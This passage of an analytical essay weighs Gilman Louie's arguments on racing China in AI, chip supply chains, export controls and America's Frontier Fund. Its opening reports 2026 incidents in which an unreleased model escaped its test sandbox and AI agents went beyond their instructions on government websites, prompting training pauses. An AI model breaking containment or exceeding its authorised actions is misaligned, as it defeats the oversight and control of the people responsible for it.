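In 2026 two leading American companies briefly did something like what Louie's caller had wanted. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave a second reason, which was early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

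OpenAI paused again in September after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites and, in one case, posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company halted training within hours of disclosing the incidents and said it would resume only when it had more safeguards in place. On September 28 it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. This complicates the view that smarter models are safer, because the persistence that made the model more useful also made it harder to trust.

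Anthropic's delay was different in that no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he accepts much of Louie's reasoning. He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks the danger is greatest midway through AI's development. Louie wants to hurry through that period, but Amodei wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

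Amodei has the stronger argument here. Going faster shortens the dangerous period only if developers solve the problems of control at the same pace, and both companies said they stopped because their safeguards had fallen behind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In Louie's analogy, by contrast, the parent corrects the child after she throws the food. Amodei still leaves a good deal unproved. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

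The pauses show that a company can stop training its next model even when its older ones are widely used, which answers Louie's practical objection. They are much weaker evidence that a long or general moratorium is feasible, because each company chose its own dates and could resume when it liked. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival labs, but that agreement would be difficult.

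When one company stops, the national lead shrinks only a little because the others carry on. If every American laboratory had stopped for six weeks while Chinese ones continued, they would have lost between about a ninth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months. A year-long pause could use up all of it. Louie's worry about China is therefore a serious objection to a long American pause but a weak one to a short delay.

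The case against a pause also depends on what China would do. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, who writes about Chinese AI for the Asia Society, calls the claim that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS". Nobody has tested whether it would. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, and Amodei welcomed a hotline for reporting incidents, but neither step commits anyone to slow down. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

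### A strong China and a strong United States

Louie emphasizes speed in competing with China, but he does not want China to be weak. In The Record's *Gilman Louie and the dance with Wolf Warriors* (June 2022), he said the two countries depend on each other in a way that earlier rivals did not. His "biggest fear" was a weak China facing a weak United States, because a leader in trouble at home may look for an enemy abroad and be tempted by one who seems vulnerable. At FiRe he said again that he wanted China's economy to be strong and trade to be stable, with restrictions on only a few technologies.

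This is hard to reconcile with his view that AI will change "everything". If it does, a country that falls behind in AI will eventually fall behind economically, and China would become the weak country Louie fears. He could reply that China only needs to use AI well, not lead in it, which is roughly the strategy Chan describes.

Louie respected Chinese planning and said he would sooner bet on China's engineers than on America's lawyers in a technical race. He joked that since the Chinese were always accused of stealing, Americans should steal China's list of priority technologies, which ran from microelectronics and AI to fusion. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, took the opposite view before Congress in 2025: "We won’t beat China by copying China" (quoted in R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security*). The argument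 is over whether the government should pay for the technologies on the list, since sharing the same priorities is harmless enough.

Louie's respect for China's plans may have led him to overrate its growth. He told The Record that China was "scheduled" to overtake America's economy by 2030. According to the World Bank, China's output at market exchange rates was about three-quarters of America's in 2021 but a little under two-thirds in 2024, so the forecast now looks very unlikely to come true. Adjusted for lower Chinese prices, however, China's economy was already larger than America's before he spoke. His other date, 2027 for the modernisation of the Chinese armed forces, is still to come.

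At FiRe he also defended open science. Researchers come to America from all over the world because it publishes basic research, he said, and too much secrecy can make the world less stable. Applications of that research do need protection. Basic research is difficult to separate from its applications in AI, because a model that a laboratory publishes for other researchers is also a working product.

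He told the chief executives in the same audience that technology is "not neutral" and that they could no longer sell it without caring whether it helped with surveillance or killed civilians. He said Silicon Valley had promised in the 1980s to save people from Orwell's *1984* but had then created it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a company can suffer for taking such a stand.

Louie applied the same thinking to jobs. In 2022 he warned that within ten years AI could displace white-collar workers, including lawyers, accountants and doctors, as well as blue-collar ones. By his figures, about 90% of innovation jobs had gone to five coastal cities, while the rest of the country got work packing boxes in warehouses. He wanted engineers to design AI as "human force multipliers", with machines doing the drudgery and people making the difference in performance. He proposed a "grand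 bargain" between the government, technology companies, Wall Street and industry to achieve this. He did not say what would stop a company from replacing its staff if that was cheaper, and the bargain will be harder to keep if companies have to move faster.

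## Chips, supply chains and America's Frontier Fund

Louie's case for speed depends on the claim that power in AI comes from hardware. He explained this in May 2021 on the panel at Brookings. Thinking ahead of an adversary, he said, "requires a huge amount of computation", so better AI needs more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute needs advanced chips, and Taiwan, about 110 miles from China, makes most of them, chiefly at TSMC. If that supply were cut off, Louie said, the United States would lose consumer electronics and the ability to power the systems that protect it.

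Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, done on thousands of chips at once. Each new generation of chips fits more transistors into the same area and does more work for the same electricity. Engineers name the generations in nanometres (5, 3, 2), although the numbers no longer measure any particular part of the chip. A country without access to the best chips can still train a large model on older ones, but it needs more chips, more power and more time. The added cost and delay are serious in a close race.

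Schmidt told the same audience that software spreads too quickly to control, but that hardware can be controlled. The AI commission therefore wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. Louie thought the country already had such a lead in design and software, but that the factories were "not on this shore". In 2021, America was comfortably ahead if TSMC's factories were included, but its lead was much thinner if only factories on American soil counted.

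Louie overstated one part of the argument when he said that US intelligence and military systems were "totally dependent" on chips of 5 nanometres and below. Many weapons run on legacy chips, made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres and larger. New fabs for the most advanced chips would do little to secure the supply of these older ones.

### The $35 billion and the CHIPS Act

Louie called the $35 billion the commission wanted for chipmaking a down payment. That was a fair description, since TSMC alone had just announced plans to invest $100 billion, as Schmidt pointed out. Louie also wanted more research funding and a national microelectronics strategy run from the White House.

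Congress went further than the commission had asked. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52.7 billion, with $39 billion for factories and most of the rest for research. A separate tax credit covered a quarter of the cost of new plants and equipment. TSMC's first Arizona fab began large-scale production of 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and by the end of 2025 Intel was also making chips in Arizona with its most advanced process.

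No American fab made chips at that level before the act, so the subsidies and the tax credit did expand what the country could produce, but they did not end its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, which left its Arizona fab at least a generation behind. TSMC made Nvidia's AI chips in Arizona but still did the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, in Taiwan.

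### A small yard and the chips outside it

Louie favours the narrow trade restrictions that Biden administration officials called "small yard, high fence", and he wants allies to share their supply chains. In 2022 he told CyberScoop that the most important measure for his fund was the diversity of the chip supply chain. That is somewhat at odds with his remark at Brookings that advanced chips had to be made in America. Building chip factories in several friendly countries would also diversify the supply chain, and would probably be cheaper, but each ally wants the jobs at home.

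Louie also pays attention to legacy chips, because a shortage of them stopped truck production. In 2021 American carmakers parked thousands of nearly finished pickups while they waited for parts, some of which cost very little. Another shortage began in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks Honda had halted production at a factory in Mexico.

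Louie was right about this danger. Export controls don't protect against it because they limit what China can buy, and the carmakers were hurt when China withheld chips. The remedy is other suppliers, but they would struggle to compete on price without help. The CHIPS Act set aside $2 billion for legacy chips, a small part of its total funding.

Louie has also made a weaker supply-chain claim, that making a solar panel burns three years' worth of its energy output in coal. Researchers usually estimate that a current panel takes about a year to make up for the energy used to make it, which is called its energy payback time, and panels normally last 25 years or more. Louie may have been counting the heat in the coal rather than the electricity it produces. A coal plant turns only 35–40% of that heat into electricity, so a payback time of one year means burning coal with two and a half to three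 times as much heat as the panel's yearly output. On that reading his figure is roughly right but misleading, because the panel's electricity replaces power that a coal plant would have generated with the same losses.

### Do export controls work?

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Supporters argue that computing power is the part of AI development that China finds hardest to replace. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, lent support to this argument in 2024 when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The supply chain also has a natural bottleneck, because one Dutch company, ASML, sells all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

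Critics reply that the controls can be evaded and that they push Chinese companies to develop replacements. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had shut down a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips. On the same day President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of the chips involved, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. By then SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones for more than two years without ASML's best machines. Reuters reported the same month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

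Critics say the small gap between American and Chinese models shows that the controls failed, while supporters think the gap would be even smaller without them. Neither view can be tested directly, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. The case for restricting chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for restricting chips, so if Louie wants a small yard of restricted technologies, the machines should go in first. A smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, but an extreme-ultraviolet machine is the size of a bus and needs regular service from its maker.

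### Why Louie started another fund

Louie thinks venture capital neglects deep tech, the science- and hardware-based technology that America's Frontier Fund backs. A software start-up may find customers within months and repay its investors quickly. A hardware company needs equipment and often a factory, and Louie estimates that such a company takes about ten years to build. That is roughly the life of a typical venture fund, which must then return its investors' money. Louie's co-founder, Jordan Blashek, told CyberScoop that the technical risk also puts investors off.

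In his 2023 talk with Diamandis, Louie said that quantum computing, fusion and the simulation of a human cell had each always seemed 20 years away, but that with AI modelling they might now take five to ten. That would mean 2028 to 2033, so it is too early to call him wrong, though Insurance Journal's *Fund Trying to Turn New Mexico Desert into an Advanced Tech Hub* (2026) noted in March that no fusion power plant existed. His forecast also weakens the fund's reason for existing, because ordinary investors will need less persuading if deep tech pays off sooner.

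Some of them have already changed their minds. The same article describes a shift in Silicon Valley from software to heavy industry and weapons, and Castelion, which makes hypersonic missiles, raised $350 million in December 2025. The funding gap Louie saw in 2022 was real, but a fund that aims to fill it now has to show that its companies could not have raised the money elsewhere.

### The fund and the non-profit

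Blashek incorporated the organisation in September 2021, while Congress was debating the chip subsidies. It opened in 2022 as a for-profit investment fund housed in a non-profit, which was meant to keep the fund to its mission. CyberScoop named Schmidt, the investor Peter Thiel and Craigslist founder Craig Newmark among the donors. The organisation's leaders said these donors had given to the non-profit, not the fund. Mathews (2024), in *New Mexico’s sovereign wealth fund is investing $50M*, also named the investor Mark Cuban as a donor.

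The organisation also leads the Quad Investors Network, which the White House announced in May 2022. The Quad is a diplomatic partnership between the United States, Japan, Australia and India, and the network was meant to get investors from the four countries to back emerging technology together. It applies Louie's idea of shared supply chains to investment. Investors may find it easier to cooperate than governments, though an Indian fund and an American one can still disagree about where to build a factory.

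Louie also wants more investment away from the coasts. *The time to act is now*, on the America's Frontier Fund website, describes a reservoir of untapped talent "beyond the five dominant coastal tech cities". The plan was to set up regional centres that connect laboratories and universities with investors, and to pay for equipment that several companies could share. New Mexico was the first place to try it.

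### New Mexico's money

In November 2022 America's Frontier Fund announced that New Mexico's State Investment Council, which invests the state's oil and gas revenue, had committed up to $100 million. It was the council's largest commitment to a single venture fund, according to the Associated Press article *New Mexico investment council commits record $100M in fund* (2022). In return Louie's organisation would build a "venture studio" in Albuquerque called Roadrunner.

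Roadrunner's staff visit laboratories to look for research that might sell, whereas an ordinary venture firm waits for founders to bring it a company. They then help the scientist start a business, providing office space, recruiters and lawyers. Luis Chavez, a former researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, founded Hydrosonics this way to make cheaper hydrogen. Within a year the company had raised about $875,000 in venture capital, along with some state money. This is a useful start for one scientist, but very small compared with the goal of rebuilding American industry.

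The council rearranged its commitment in August 2024. The Albuquerque Journal's *State Investment Council earmarks $50M for new Roadrunner Venture Studios fund* reports that half went to Roadrunner and its new fund for very young companies, and half went to a separate Louie fund that would back the studio's companies at a later stage. America's Frontier Fund was about to receive federal loans, and council staff feared that the rules on follow-on investments would slow or restrict the companies.

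New Mexico's history shows the risk of regional investing. Before 2019 the state lost money on more than $500 million of local investments, a programme that its investment officer, Jon Clark, called both an economic and a fiscal failure. The council has since dropped its rigid rules about where companies are headquartered, and it lets most venture funds pass over local businesses that will not make money. But it specifically asked Roadrunner to build companies in New Mexico. The studio has good laboratories nearby, including Los Alamos and Sandia, but it may have to turn away a founder who would do better elsewhere, or lose one, as Albuquerque lost Microsoft in the company's early years.

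### From $500 million to $315 million

The fund's fundraising target has shrunk. In 2022 it asked members of Congress for $1 billion, according to a New York Times report cited in The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023). In 2023 Louie spoke of $500 million. By July 2025 the organisation was raising up to $315 million for its first fund, with $175 million in government loans and $140 million in private capital, according to a Business Insider story summarised by Ground News (2025). It is unclear whether the fund reached that total.

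The loans come from a programme run by the Pentagon and the Small Business Administration. Mathews (2026), in *The Pentagon is committing $150M to a maritime-tech VC fund*, reports that the Pentagon listed America's Frontier Fund among 17 funds it had added in early 2025. The programme had accepted 23 of the more than 386 firms that had applied since it began. According to the article, another accepted fund, Mare Liberum, can borrow up to $150 million if it raises $120 million privately. Interest accrues, but the fund makes no payments for ten years. Louie's fund planned to borrow in the same proportion, $1.25 for every private dollar.

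This suits slow companies, but it gives the private investors more to gain or lose. Suppose Louie's fund borrowed on similar terms at an illustrative 5% interest. After ten years it would owe about $285 million. If its $315 million of investments had doubled to $630 million, the private investors would have $345 million, nearly two and a half times their money before fees. If the investments were worth only what the fund had paid for them, the private investors would have $30 million left of their original $140 million. The government would be repaid in both cases, and would lose money only if the investments were worth less than the debt.

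The fund's known investments are more varied than Louie's speeches about chips suggest. In June 2025 it co-led a $64 million round in Tacta Systems, which develops robots dexterous enough for factory work, according to MergerLinks' *America’s Frontier Fund and SBVA led a $64m Series* (2025). In January 2026 it co-led a $24 million round in Antheia, which makes drug ingredients by biological methods and plans to manufacture in the United States. It has also backed Venus Aerospace, which makes hypersonic engines.

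All three fit the aim of rebuilding American manufacturing, but none makes the chips that AI runs on. A $315 million fund could not pay for an advanced fab, which costs more than $10 billion. It can at most support new materials, design tools and packaging methods that larger companies then adopt.

The fund's returns are not public. New Mexico's recent state-focused investments had earned 7.3% a year after fees by late 2025, less than two US stock indices returned, but that figure covers dozens of venture funds, so it cannot be used to judge Louie's. Mathews pointed out in 2024 that a new studio or venture firm can take a decade to show results. That is a reasonable defence for now, though it also means Louie can raise a second fund before anyone knows how the first one performed.

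### How it differs from In-Q-Tel

Unlike In-Q-Tel, which required each company to deliver something for the CIA, America's Frontier Fund has no government customer. It must repay its loans and satisfy investors who want a profit, so a company can succeed for the fund even if no government office buys its product. The two sometimes invest in the same company, as with Antheia, which In-Q-Tel backed before Louie's fund did.

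Rick Ledgett, a former National Security Agency official who now works in investment, told CyberScoop that the profit motive can lead to decisions that are good for investors but bad for national security. He thought Louie's organisation addressed this problem. The non-profit may help, but the fund's debt increases the pressure to make money. Because interest builds up for ten years, the fund needs a few very large winners, whereas In-Q-Tel could keep a useful microphone company going in a tiny market.

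### Advisers who invest

The most persistent criticism of the fund is that people who advised the government to pay for certain technologies then set up a business to invest in them. *Working the Refs*, published in May 2022 by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, notes that the AI commission had recommended an investment consortium modelled on In-Q-Tel. Within months of the commission's final report, Schmidt's associates had formed a similar organisation, with Louie in charge. The fund could raise the value of Schmidt's own stakes in defence, AI and chip companies by investing in those companies. Louie had a possible conflict of interest through his other venture firm, Alsop Louie Partners.

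The group described what could go wrong but did not show that anyone had steered money to themselves. Louie told Mathews two years later that there was "no crossover" between the philanthropy and the for-profit work, and that the donors had no financial interest in the fund. If so, Schmidt gains nothing directly when the fund does well, but he could still gain if it backed a company he already partly owned, or one of that company's customers. Louie did not address that possibility, or his own position as an adviser to the president who was also raising money. Publishing the donors' overlapping investments would resolve more of these concerns than a general assurance.

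The same question came up over the 5G report that Louie and Milo Medin, a vice president at Google, wrote in 2019 for the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt chaired. They warned that America might fall behind China because the military held much of the mid-band spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry a lot of data over a useful distance. Tech Transparency Project pointed out that Google's parent company stood to benefit if the Pentagon gave some up. That was true, but the advice in this case was sound. Every American with a phone also stood to benefit, and the government later auctioned some of those frequencies to mobile companies.

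The Intercept published a more embarrassing story in 2023. On February 1 that year, a man who gave his name as Tom stood in for Blashek at a finance event in Manhattan. Jack Poulson, who runs the watchdog Tech Inquiry, published audio of Tom telling other guests that if "the China-Taiwan situation happens", some of the fund's investments would rise tenfold overnight. Tom said the fund looked for choke points, such as a component with a total market of $200 million on which businesses worth $50 billion depended. If only China made it, a war would make any other supplier extremely valuable. The fund did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

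Tom's logic is close to Louie's own. Someone has to invest in a second supplier before a crisis, and few will do so unless they expect to profit if the crisis comes. A country with more such suppliers would also suffer less in a war, so the remark is poor evidence that the fund wants a war. The difficulty is that Louie was then advising the president and the State Department while running a fund whose holdings would gain value if Washington took the threat to Taiwan more seriously.
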